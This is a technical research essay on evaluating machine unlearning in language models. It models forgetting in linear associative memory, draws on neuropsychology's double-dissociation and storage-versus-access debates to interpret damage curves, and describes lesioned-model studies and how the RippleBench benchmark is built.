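Kohonen described this construction in 1972, according to *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper behind ROME, treats a weight matrix in each of GPT's middle layers as such a memory. Two other papers support this comparison. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem that the weights of a linear layer trained by gradient descent equal their starting values plus a sum of such products, and *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows how training can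 produce them when the embeddings are nearly at right angles.

Suppose all keys and values have length 1, and the values are at right angles to each other. The memory responds to a query $x$ with $Wx$, and the score of answer $i$ is $v_i \cdot Wx = k_i \cdot x$. Suppose the fact to forget is that France's capital is Paris, with key $k_f$ and value $v_f$, and a neighbouring fact is that Spain's capital is Madrid. The two facts' keys have cosine $c = 0.8$. A query about Spain gives Madrid a score of 1 and Paris a score of 0.8, because the keys overlap. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats this leakage as noise, which grows with the number of stored facts. Also assume there are many more possible answers than stored facts, so nobody can work out a missing answer by elimination.

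**Subtraction** replaces $W$ with $W - v_f k_f^\top$. This is pure removal, because nothing in the new matrix depends on $v_f$. Madrid keeps its score of 1, and the damage curve is a cliff, with total loss at the target and none beside it. The query about France now gives Madrid 0.8 and Paris 0, so the memory may return a confident wrong answer.

**Projection** deletes the direction $k_f$ from every query by replacing $W$ with $W(I - k_f k_f^\top)$. Paris is gone here too. But the query about Spain has lost the part of its key that it shared with France, and Madrid's score falls to

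$$k_n \cdot (k_n - c\,k_f) = 1 - c^2,$$

where $k_n$ is the neighbour's key. The loss is $c^2$, which is 0.64 for Madrid and 0.25 for a fact with $c = 0.5$. This is removal plus disruption of a shared feature.

**A soft gate** is a form of suppression that leaves $W$ unchanged and multiplies its output by $1 - (k_f \cdot x)^2$. This factor is zero for the query about France, and Madrid again drops to $1 - c^2$.

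**A hard gate** is a form of suppression that blocks the output only when $k_f \cdot x$ exceeds a threshold, say 0.9. Damage therefore starts abruptly at the threshold, and any neighbour with $c$ below 0.9 keeps its full score.

**Local noise** adds $(k_f \cdot x)\,r$ to the output, where $r$ is a fixed random vector that shifts each answer's score by about 3 in either direction. The true answer's score of 1 is still present but hidden by the noise. A neighbour receives the same noise scaled down by $c$. In a choice between the right answer and one unrelated answer, the memory would give the right one 59% of the time at the target, 62% at $c = 0.8$, 68% at $c = 0.5$ and 99% at $c = 0.1$. Local noise counts as obfuscation only because the noise is a separate part that someone could take out again. If a developer added it directly to $W$ and kept no record of $r$, only the sum $v_f + r$ would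 remain, and with enough noise this would amount to removal.

**Global noise** causes general disruption by adding an independent random number to every entry of $W$. Every query of length 1 receives equally large noise, whatever its direction, so the damage curve is flat. With noise of the same size as before, accuracy in the two-way choice would be 59% at every distance.

| Intervention | Madrid's loss ($c = 0.8$) | Loss at $c = 0.5$ | Paris's score on the Spain query | Is Paris still stored? |
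|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Projection | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0 | No |
| Soft gate | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Local noise | 0 on average, spread 2.4 | 0 on average, spread 1.5 | 0.80, spread 2.4 | Yes |
| Global noise | 0 on average, spread 3 | 0 on average, spread 3 | 0.80, spread 3 | Yes, under the noise |

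Subtraction leaves a cliff only if the answers are at right angles to each other. If the values for Paris and Madrid had a similarity of $b$, Madrid would lose $bc$ when the French fact was subtracted, the same product of two similarities that appears in the overlap formula. With $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the loss is 0.4. Real models probably have overlapping representations of capital cities, so even clean removal would produce a slope.

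A different process can also produce the $c^2$ pattern. Dolgova and Stich prove that when gradient ascent deletes one point from a linear regression, the extra squared error on another point, relative to retraining, grows with the square of the dot product between the two. This happens because the prediction shifts in proportion to the dot product, and the loss squares that shift. A $c^2$ curve in an experiment would therefore be weak evidence of which process produced it.

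### Separating projection from the soft gate

Projection destroys the fact and the soft gate leaves it intact, but they produce identical distance curves at every strength. At strength $s$, the projection is $W(I - s\,k_f k_f^\top)$ and the gate is $1 - s(k_f \cdot x)^2$. Both give the target a score of $1 - s$ and the neighbour a score of $1 - sc^2$.

The most direct way to tell a soft gate from projection is to try removing the gate. Removing a soft gate brings Paris back at full strength, along with Madrid, but projection has no gate to remove. In a real network, however, nobody knows in advance whether there is a gate or where it might be.

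Wrong answers on neighbouring questions can also help distinguish the two mechanisms. After projection, Paris scores zero on the query about Spain. Behind the soft gate it scores $c(1 - c^2)$, which is 0.29 at $c = 0.8$. This score is largest at a middle distance, $c \approx 0.58$, where it reaches 0.38. The ratio of Paris's score to Madrid's is more informative than Paris's raw score, because the gate shrinks both by the same factor. At $c = 0.8$, Paris still scores 0.8 times as much as Madrid, as it did before the intervention. An experimenter could look for this by recording which wrong answers a model ranks highest on neighbouring questions, as well as how often it is wrong.

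If the forgotten answer keeps turning up on related questions, some of the information has survived. Its absence is weaker evidence, because the fact may be gone or a filter may be deleting "Paris" from every output while $W$ stays intact. Such a filter would also damage performance on every other question whose answer is Paris, including ones with keys far from $k_f$, so a test that measured distance only between questions could miss it.

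The mechanisms also make different predictions about retraining on neighbours. Suppose training the gated memory on Spain and Madrid lowers the gate's strength $s$ until Madrid's score is back at 1. Then $s$ must be zero, so Paris returns too, even though the training didn't include it. After projection, training on Madrid adds only multiples of Madrid's own value to $W$, so Paris stays at zero however long the training lasts. But training could also repair the gated memory by storing Madrid more strongly in $W$ and leaving the gate closed, and then Paris would stay suppressed. So the return of a forgotten fact is good evidence of suppression, but its failure to return is weaker evidence of removal.

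### How measurement changes the shape

The curves so far show the scores inside the memory. Experimenters usually plot accuracy, which can look different for the same intervention. The soft gate multiplies the scores of all answers by the same factor, so Madrid still scores higher than Paris (0.36 to 0.29), and the top answer is right for every neighbour. A smooth $c^2$ curve in the scores therefore becomes an abrupt drop in accuracy.

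Projection shrinks different answers by different amounts, so it can cause errors. Suppose a third fact's key has cosine 0.8 with Spain's and 0.5 with France's. On the query about Spain, its answer originally scored 0.8 and Madrid scored 1. After projection, its answer scores $0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, which is higher than Madrid's 0.36, so the query returns the wrong answer. In this example, accuracy distinguishes projection from the soft gate, but it doesn't distinguish the soft gate from the hard gate or subtraction.

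Su and colleagues measured both quantities on the same real models. They unlearned sets of Wikipedia passages from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by gradient ascent, then tested the forgotten passages, other passages from the same domain, and passages from other domains:

| Material | Growth in perplexity | Log growth, relative to the forget set | Fall in accuracy | Fall, relative to the forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
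| Forget set | 4.97 times | 100% | 9.3 points | 100% |
| Same domain | 3.49 times | 78% | 3.6 points | 39% |
| Other domains | 2.31 times | 52% | 2.9 points | 31% |

Measured by perplexity, the damage looks broad and declines gradually with distance from the target, while measured by accuracy it looks concentrated on the target, with a low plateau beyond. The two metrics capture different effects, so neither alone gives the true curve. Perplexity covers every token in a passage, so it rises when a model gets worse at ordinary phrasing, even if the model can still answer questions about the content. Accuracy changes only when a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

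That threshold can hide a lot of damage. A question's margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. Suppose the margins in a set of questions are spread evenly between 1 and 5. If an intervention lowers every margin by 4 near the target, 2.5 at a middle distance and 1 far away, the share of answers that become wrong is 75%, then 37.5%, then zero, so the damage curve is a straight line. The curve shows no damage to the distant topics, even though the margin of every question there has fallen by 1.

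#### Unequal difficulty

Differences in difficulty can make a damage curve slope even when the intervention affects every question equally. Suppose an intervention lowers every margin by 2, regardless of distance. If the questions near the target are specialist ones with margins between 1 and 3, half of them become wrong. If the distant questions are easy ones with margins between 3 and 7, none do. The effect would look targeted on the plot, although it is as uniform as global noise. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when a patient's spared ability may simply be the easier one. Comparing only questions that had similar margins before the intervention would remove this artefact, and so would plotting the margins themselves.

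Questions that the original model couldn't answer can't show damage, so they flatten the curve wherever they are common. Sondej and Yang dropped the questions on which Llama-3.1-8B did worse than chance, which cut their biology set from 189 to 144.

#### The chance floor

On four-option questions, a model that knows a share $q$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random scores $0.25 + 0.75q$ on average. Suppose it knows 60% of the answers near the target and 80% far away, and an intervention removes half of its knowledge at both distances. Accuracy falls from 70% to 47.5% near the target, a loss of 22.5 points, and from 85% to 55% far away, a loss of 30 points, so the damage seems to increase with distance. Subtracting 0.25 from each accuracy and dividing by 0.75 recovers $q$, which falls by half at both distances.

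The correction assumes that the floor is 25%. In RippleBench the answer is C about 44% of the time, so a model that always picked C would score about 44%. Gradient ascent can also make a model favour some answers over others instead of guessing evenly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which ascent moves probability away from unlikely answers toward ones that are already likely. If a forgotten answer has a probability of 1% and two alternatives have 90% and 9%, one further ascent step of size 1 on the logits raises the first alternative to about 96% and cuts the second to about 4%. A model that favours one wrong answer this strongly could score well below 25%.

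Once accuracy has fallen to chance, it can't show further damage. In one of Sondej and Yang's runs, accuracy levelled off at chance while the probability of generating the harmful answer kept falling. A strength curve based on accuracy would suggest that unlearning had finished. A distance curve based on accuracy could be flat around the target even if the damage was greatest at the target itself.

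#### The kind of question

Sondej and Yang also tried lowering the logit of the harmful answer directly. The model largely stopped producing the answer but could still recognise it in a multiple-choice question. Damage curves based on recall and on recognition would have different heights for the same model, and might also have different shapes.

Some multiple-choice questions can also be guessed from their form. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. They suspect that some of the apparent recovery is guessing. The samples are small, though, at about 11 of 21 questions against 1 of 7.

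#### Averaging over topics

Because $D(x)$ is an average, it can decline smoothly even when every individual gate is all-or-nothing. Suppose a model has unlearned a hundred topics, each behind its own hard gate, with thresholds spread evenly between cosines of 0.5 and 1. The gate blocks a neighbour in 60% of cases when its cosine with the topic is 0.8, and in 20% of cases when it is 0.6. The average loss of 60% at 0.8 is close to the 64% that projection would cause. Plotting each topic separately, or at least the spread of the deltas at each distance, would distinguish the two mechanisms, because gates leave each neighbour either untouched or fully blocked, while projection partly weakens them all.

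## What lesion studies can infer from damage

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they see which abilities an injury has impaired and try to work out what it did to the patient's mind. They have argued for decades over two questions that also matter for unlearned models: whether two abilities depend on separate mechanisms, and whether a patient has lost a piece of knowledge or can no longer reach it. More recently, researchers have deliberately damaged language models and examined them much as a clinician would a patient.

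### The argument from double dissociation

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when damage impairs one ability and spares another. The standard unlearning result fits this description, since the score on hazardous biology falls while the score on general knowledge stays about the same. With only one intervention, this is a single dissociation, which is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

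Damage that impairs one ability and spares another does not prove that only the first depends on the damaged area. Hans-Lukas Teuber explained why in 1955, with an example that Davies examines in detail in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight, but suppose it spares the same ability by touch. The temporal lobes may serve sight and not touch, or both abilities may depend on them and sight may fail first. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, make the comparison with a damaged knee, which may prevent someone from running but not from walking normally, even though walking also uses the knee.

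Teuber's solution was to look for a second patient, injured in a different place, who shows the opposite pattern. The two patients together form a double dissociation, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Patient A fails the visual task, so A's injury has damaged something that the visual task needs.
2. A passes the tactile task, so that task can manage without whatever A has lost.
3. Patient B passes the visual task and fails the tactile one. This counts against the idea that A passed the tactile task only because it is easier.
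4. Both patients' minds had the same organisation before their injuries.
5. An injury can take components away but can't add new ones, and the remaining components carry on as before.
6. So each task needs something that the other doesn't.

Teuber called this pattern "conclusive proof". Davies argues that reasoning from it is inference to the best explanation, like most reasoning from evidence to theory, and that other explanations always remain possible. The pattern has still changed psychologists' minds. In the 1960s, they generally believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. One patient, HM, fitted this theory because he had a normal short-term memory but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits he had just been given, yet he learned new material normally, which contradicted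 the theory.

Experiments on language models can easily satisfy premise 4 by starting with identical copies of one model. Premise 5 is harder to satisfy. Ablation roughly satisfies it, but unlearning can violate it, because unlearning is a form of training, and training can build new mechanisms as well as damage old ones. For example, RMU's misdirection of dangerous text has no counterpart in the original model.

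Even a perfect double dissociation would not be evidence that knowledge was removed. Suppose a developer puts a hard gate on virology in one copy of a model and a hard gate on cybersecurity in another. Each copy fails on one topic and passes on the other, but neither has lost any knowledge.

### One resource, two tasks

Premise 3 is weaker than it looks, because a single mechanism can sometimes produce opposite patterns at different levels of damage. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called such cases resource artefacts. For example, two tasks might draw on one resource that damage reduces, where losing more of the resource never improves performance on either task. Performance on task I holds up under moderate damage and then collapses, while performance on task II declines steadily. A patient with moderate damage might score 95% on task I and 70% on task II, and a patient with severe damage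 10% and 20%. This looks like a double dissociation because each patient is better at a different task, but the patients differ only in how much of the resource they have left.

As Davies explains, Shallice compares patients as well as tasks. If patient A does better than patient B on both tasks, A may just have more of a single resource that both tasks use. But if A does better on task I and B does better on task II, one resource can't explain the result, because whichever patient had more of it would do at least as well on both tasks.

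Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, turned this idea into a more general test. They pointed out that a single process can mimic single and double dissociations alike, and they proposed looking for a "reversed association" instead. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, give a formal version. Suppose one underlying quantity $p$ determines both scores:

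$$t_1 = g_1(p), \qquad t_2 = g_2(p),$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are monotonic, meaning that each score moves in only one direction as $p$ increases. The two scores must then always move together or always move in opposite directions. If they do both, a single quantity can't explain them.

Three versions of an unlearned model would be enough to show this. These scores are invented:

| Version | Hazardous virology | Ordinary virology |
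|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 80% |
| Q | 40% | 70% |
| R | 50% | 60% |

Both scores fall between P and Q, but between Q and R one rises and the other falls. Varying a single amount of damage therefore cannot produce all three rows. Kadlec and van Rooij note that comparing Q and R is enough to show this if a change in $p$ must move both scores in the same direction. That is a natural assumption for damage, since more of it should never raise a score.

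This test would suit unlearning experiments well. A researcher could plot the score on a neighbouring topic against the score on the target topic, using several methods at many strengths. If all the points fell along one rising curve, the methods might differ only in how much general damage they do. Points well off the curve would be evidence of at least two effects. The question sets would have to be large, because with 100 questions per topic, a 10-point gap between two models is only about 1.4 standard errors if their errors are independent.

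A reversed association still doesn't show that two topics have separate mechanisms. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which a second process depends entirely on the first, with $p_2 = -p_1^2$. If one task relies on the sum of the two processes, its score is $p_1 - p_1^2$, which rises until $p_1 = 0.5$ and then falls. The score on a second task that relies on $p_1$ alone keeps rising. As $p_1$ increases, the two scores therefore rise together and then move in opposite directions, although only $p_1$ varies independently.

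Something similar could easily happen during unlearning. Representation rerouting, for instance, gives more weight to protecting the retain set as training goes on, so performance on a neighbouring topic might fall and then recover while performance on the target keeps falling. This reversed association would come from a single schedule of damage and repair, and would be weak evidence of how the model stores the two topics.

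### Double dissociation without modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the argument more directly by producing a double dissociation in an artificial neural network with no separate components for reading abstract and concrete words. He was trying to explain a pattern in people who had trouble reading after brain damage. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, reports that one patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word.

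Plaut's network learned to turn the spelling of 40 words into their meanings, and the meanings into sounds. It represented each meaning as a pattern over 98 semantic features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. A small group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the semantic units and pulled a slightly wrong meaning toward the right one. The network mostly lost abstract words when Plaut cut connections leading from the spelling units, and concrete words when he cut connections to the clean-up units.

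*Commentary on Thomas* explains that this happened because concrete words, with their richer patterns, made better use of the feedback connections among the semantic units and so depended less on the direct route from spelling. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but in different proportions. Shallice's comparison of patients can't exclude this possibility, because if two tasks share two components and rely on them unequally, damaging each component in turn produces a genuine crossover.

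Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is largely about the word "module". Plaut damaged two places that do different jobs, and one could call those places modules. The double dissociation would then have revealed two mechanisms, but an observer who saw only the reading scores would have wrongly described them as a store of abstract words and a store of concrete words. The same mistake is possible with unlearning. Suppose one intervention damages a model's performance on virology more than on immunology, and another does the reverse. The model might have separate stores for the two subjects, or one subject might rely more on recalling names and the other on reasoning about biological mechanisms.

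Another part of Plaut's result is harder to explain this way. Malharin and colleagues report that random damage to either set of connections occasionally produced the opposite of the usual deficit. They found the same in a simpler network that linked spelling directly to meaning. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and cut between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Cutting connections from spelling to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies lost more on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the semantic units nearly always hurt concrete words more.

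Malharin and colleagues counted a network as selectively impaired if its error was larger for one kind of word, however small the difference, so some of the opposite cases may be little more than chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this argument about another single-mechanism network, whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose 100 unlearning runs damage two topics equally on average, and the difference between the topics varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. The most extreme run in each direction will show a gap of about 12 points. A researcher who published only those two runs would seem to have found a double dissociation.

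Small networks make such accidents more likely. Bullinaria trained networks on a mixture of regular and irregular patterns and measured how much each hidden unit contributed to an output. In networks with 30 hidden units, many individual contributions were larger than the sum of them all, so removing one unit could change the answer. Such large contributions were rare in networks with 100. Double dissociations in small networks became single dissociations as the networks grew, and Bullinaria recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only 10 units each, which may account for some of his reversals. Large language models have far more units, but a particular fact may still depend on only a few of them.

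The inference can also fail when a system is modular. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematically lesioning a simple electrical system, and argues that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules. Chater concludes that double dissociation is unreliable as a general principle, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

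### Lost knowledge or lost access

The closest precedent for the question about unlearning is the debate over whether patients who no longer understand a word have lost its meaning or can't retrieve it. The typical case of lost meaning is semantic dementia, in which the front parts of the temporal lobes waste away and knowledge of concepts gradually degrades. After a stroke, people may instead keep the knowledge but have trouble using it. Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015), in *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, describe two such conditions. People with Wernicke's aphasia mainly have trouble getting from the sound of a word to its meaning, while those with semantic aphasia mainly have trouble selecting the right knowledge from among its competitors.

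Beginning in 1979, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice developed five criteria for telling lost storage from lost access. The last column of this table gives the nearest equivalent for a language model:

| Criterion | If the knowledge is gone | If access has failed | Test in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same items fail in every session | Different items fail on different days | Ask each question in several wordings |
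| Frequency | Rare words suffer most | Frequency matters little | Compare the loss with how often facts occur in the training data |
| Priming | Hints don't help | Hints help | Put related text in the prompt |
| General category | The category survives after the details have gone | The category has no special advantage | Ask what kind of thing it is, then ask for details |
| Presentation rate | Slower testing doesn't help | Slower testing helps | Allow more reasoning before the answer |

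Each criterion rests on an expected difference between losing a record and failing to retrieve it. A lost record stays lost, whereas failed retrieval may succeed on a second attempt. Common words have stronger records, so they should survive longer as the store decays, but a retrieval problem should affect common and rare words alike. A hint can help weak retrieval, though it can't restore a lost record. When a record decays, the finer details should go first, so a patient might know that a canary is an animal without knowing that it is yellow. If retrieval needs time to recover after each use, a pause between questions should help.

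The evidence for consistency is fairly good, at least for storage impairment. In *The relationship between response consistency in picture naming and storage impairment*, Van Scherpenberg, Fieder and colleagues (2019) asked ten people to name the same pictures in three sessions held close together. All ten had semantic variant primary progressive aphasia, a condition in which people gradually lose the meanings of words. They tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures each time, more than word frequency, familiarity and the age at which people usually learn each word would predict. These controls matter because easy pictures would produce some consistency in almost anyone.

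Whether participants made a mistake was more consistent than which kind of mistake they made. Van Scherpenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who has lost knowledge of the features that distinguish an object may pick one of several similar objects or give no answer. All ten participants had a condition that researchers already attributed to lost storage, so the result supports the claim that lost storage produces consistent failures, but it doesn't rule out other causes of such failures.

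Some evidence goes against that second claim. Thompson and colleagues note that people with semantic aphasia, an access disorder, perform very consistently whether a task uses words or pictures, but become inconsistent when the tasks demand different amounts of mental control.

Access disorders also differ from one another. Thompson and colleagues asked 13 people with semantic aphasia and 8 with Wernicke's aphasia to match items to pictures. The test repeated a small set of related items, so the right answer on one trial was a wrong option on the next. People with Wernicke's aphasia improved at first, as repetition helped them activate the concept. People with semantic aphasia began well and then declined, as earlier answers interfered. In both groups, damage to the left prefrontal cortex predicted worse performance as the repetitions continued. A test that treated improvement with repetition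 as the sign of an access disorder would miss many of these patients.

In *On the distinction between deficits of access and deficits of storage* (1993), Rapp and Caramazza raised a more basic objection, that these criteria all depend on a theory of how storage and access work. Without such a theory, nobody can say what losing either would look like. For example, an access disorder should produce inconsistent answers if retrieval fails at random, but consistent ones if an injury can permanently block the route to certain words.

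The objection is even stronger for language models, because many of the assumptions behind the criteria concern human memory. But researchers have the advantage that they can test each criterion on a model whose mechanism they already know, such as one with a password lock or a gate they built themselves.

**Consistency.** A model that always picks its most probable token will normally give the same answer to the same prompt, so an experimenter has to vary the wording instead of repeating the session. Suppose a model scores 40% on four-option questions. It might always get 20% of the questions right and answer the rest at random, or it might have a 40% chance of getting each question right. If the experimenter asks every question in four different wordings, with the options shuffled, the model will get all four versions right for about 20% of the questions in the first case and under 3% in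 the second. This would distinguish patchy retrieval from all-or-nothing loss. It would not distinguish lost storage from a hard gate, because both are all-or-nothing.

**Frequency.** Bullinaria trained a network on some patterns 20 times as often as others and then damaged it in several ways. Removing random connections destroyed performance on the rare patterns first, as the storage theory predicts. Multiplying every weight by the same factor below one had much the same effect, even though it destroys no information, because dividing by that factor restores the weights. Rare patterns failed first because they started closest to the threshold for a correct answer. A damage curve plotted against frequency would therefore not distinguish removal from a reversible change.

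Priming a model with a hint might help if its route to an answer has become weak. A hint could instead hurt an RMU model, because text about dangerous biology triggers the misdirection. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a forgotten question to the context made a model fail the ordinary question beside it. If a hint does help, the model may simply have deduced the answer from it. Giving the same hints to a retrained control would show how much deduction contributes.

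A model that can identify a microbe as a bacterium but can't describe its toxin fits the storage pattern. This result would also fit nearly any form of unlearning that uses a retain set, since general facts are more common in ordinary text and the retain set may protect them. General facts are also usually easier, so preserved general knowledge, as evidence, has the usual weaknesses of a single dissociation.

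Slowing the presentation rate by pausing between questions can't help language models, because they don't tire and nothing carries over between separate prompts. Allowing more reasoning is only a loose substitute. If a model reaches the forgotten answer after a long chain of reasoning, its weights contained enough information to produce it, but the model may have worked the answer out from other facts.

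None of the five can identify removal by itself. Priming is probably the most useful, because if a hint restores an answer that a retrained control can't produce, that is good evidence that the information survived. A hint that fails to restore the answer is much weaker evidence that the information was removed, since the experimenter may have chosen the wrong hint.

### Language models with lesions

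In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of damage leave recognisably different symptoms. They used five models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. In each experiment they set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix in one layer to zero. The matrix was one of seven types, four from the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, and three from the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

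The damaged models then answered prompts from a test based on clinical assessments of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, made-up words and getting stuck in a loop. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of answers after attention lesions and 59.4% after feed-forward lesions, so a score that counted only whether any symptom appeared would barely have distinguished the two kinds of lesion.

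The mix of symptoms did differ between the two kinds of lesion. Roll and colleagues treated the rates of the 21 symptoms as coordinates and measured the distance between the averages for each kind, which was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66). Feed-forward lesions led to vague, formulaic and off-topic text more often.

Severity is the most obvious alternative explanation, and Roll and colleagues tested it in several ways. The distance was 4.60 points for lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms and 3.25 points for lesions that left answers of similar length. On two of the models, they also matched lesions by how much each one changed the next-token probabilities and the final activations, and the profiles still differed. They acknowledge that the matching doesn't equalise the lesions' functional impact across all models and layers. Even so, a simple difference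 in severity seems an unlikely explanation.

The difference between the symptom profiles of attention and feed-forward lesions is real but small. If all 21 symptoms contributed equally to the distance of 3.73 points, each would differ by only 0.8 points. Loops (in about 43% of the damaged models' answers) and off-topic text (in about 39%) dominate both profiles, so by a rough calculation the two average profiles should have a cosine above 0.99. Between model families, the same kind of lesion gave profiles with an average cosine of about 0.94, so the choice of model seems to affect the profile more than the kind of lesion does. Averages over thousands of answers can reveal the effect of the lesion, but it would be hard to tell from one damaged model which kind it had.

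Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, reduced the number of symptoms by 81%. The symptom profiles before and after tuning were similar, with an average correlation of 0.857, although a few very common symptoms may account for much of that. This suggests that the height of a damage curve is a poor guide to the mechanism behind it. The same lesions can produce five times as many symptoms in one model as in another, even when both fail in much the same ways, so researchers should compare the shapes of the curves after adjusting for height.

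Model size also affected the results. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, perhaps because other layers compensated. Symptoms appeared when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once. An intervention that seems harmless may therefore have destroyed a component that the model can do without.

A list of symptoms is not enough to identify a mechanism, because the same symptom can evidently arise in different ways in different systems. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia in the same way as the damaged models' answers. Meaning was unclear in 45% of the human texts and 14% of the models' answers, while loops were about four times as common in the models' answers. In a smaller set that experts had scored, 50 of 306 human texts matched one of the classic aphasia syndromes, but none of the 255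 model texts did.

Patients and models do share some difficulties. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (2026), Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can describe images. They then asked it to name 175 pictures that 88 people with aphasia had also named. For six of eight response types, pictures that often drew that response from patients tended to draw it from the model too, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two exceptions were real words that sound like the right one and made-up words that don't. Yang and colleagues had predicted both, because the model has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word.

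That result shows how a known gap in a system can predict which errors will match. It also shows that which items fail depends partly on the items themselves. A stroke and random noise in a computer model have little in common physically, yet to some extent they affect the same pictures. If two unlearning methods damage the same questions, those questions may just be fragile, and the methods may still work quite differently.

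### An index for double dissociations

Roll and colleagues damaged individual matrices, but a network's abilities may not be divided by matrix or by neuron. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for divisions between subspaces, which are sets of directions in the activations. A direction can involve every neuron, so two abilities can use all the same neurons and still occupy separate subspaces.

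They measured the separation with a double dissociation index. Ablating the subspace for task 1 should lower accuracy on task 1, which is a selective drop, and leave task 2 alone. Any loss on task 2 is a collateral drop. The same goes for the other subspace. If $S$ is the smaller of the two selective drops and $C$ is the larger of the two collateral drops, the index is

$$\text{DDI} = \max(S - C,\ 0).$$

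If the selective drops are 60 and 50 points and the collateral drops are 10 and 20, the index is $0.50 - 0.20 = 0.30$, so a strong result from one ablation can't make up for a poor result from another.

Saha and colleagues applied the index to small recurrent networks, which process their input step by step. Each network had 256 units and was trained on 11 tasks. They compared the task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with the task of picking the stronger of two stimuli. Ablating selected units gave an index of 0.59 in one type of network and exactly zero in another, which earlier researchers had judged not to be modular. When they searched for subspaces instead of units in this second type, the index rose to 0.37 for subspaces at right angles to each other and to 0.47 when they allowed other angles.

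They found similar separations between grammar and meaning in language models, but only by checking whether sentences with the same grammar lay close together in one subspace and sentences with the same meaning lay close together in the other. They didn't ablate either subspace and measure what the model could no longer do, so there is no index for the language models. A model could represent grammar and meaning separately and then use them together.

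The index could be useful for unlearning. Researchers could unlearn virology in one copy of a model and cybersecurity in another, then test both copies on both topics. They would first need to correct the scores for chance, because otherwise the index could never exceed 0.45 for a model that began at 70% on four-option questions. Broad damage would still be hard to interpret. In the second type of network, interventions on individual units made the two tasks look inseparable, while interventions on subspaces separated them fairly well. So if an unlearning method damages knowledge of immunology along with virology, the model may still store the two separately enough for a more precise method to tell them apart.

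## Damage by distance from the forgotten topic

RippleBench tests models that have unlearned hazardous biology, using questions on topics that range from the unlearned material to unrelated subjects. Rinberg and colleagues built it because they found no benchmark that systematically measured how damage from unlearning spreads to other topics.

### How RippleBench builds its curve

The question set starts from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, names the Wikipedia topic that each question mainly tests. For example, it labels a question about how anthrax toxin is produced *Bacillus anthracis*. This gives 584 seed topics. For each seed, a search system ranks the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar text embeddings, and an article's rank is its distance from the seed. Claude then extracts five to ten facts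 from each article and writes five four-option questions about them. The set has 352,961 questions on 70,706 topics.

For the seed *Influenza B virus*, the ranking looks like this:

| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
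| 500 and above | Berkeley DB, lists of films |

The same rank can mean different degrees of relatedness for different seeds. Wikipedia has so much on influenza that an article at rank 400 may still be closely related, whereas articles around rank 50 for the Hadza people of Tanzania are already becoming less relevant. Rank can also be misleading when a name has several meanings. For example, the nearest article to Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used, is about an album.

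Rinberg and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two articles was closer to a seed. When one article came from the top ten of the ranking and the other from far down it, the workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. When both were far away, for instance one from ranks 100–250 and the other from ranks 500–1,000, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The ranking is therefore meaningful near the target, but small differences in rank further out probably aren't.

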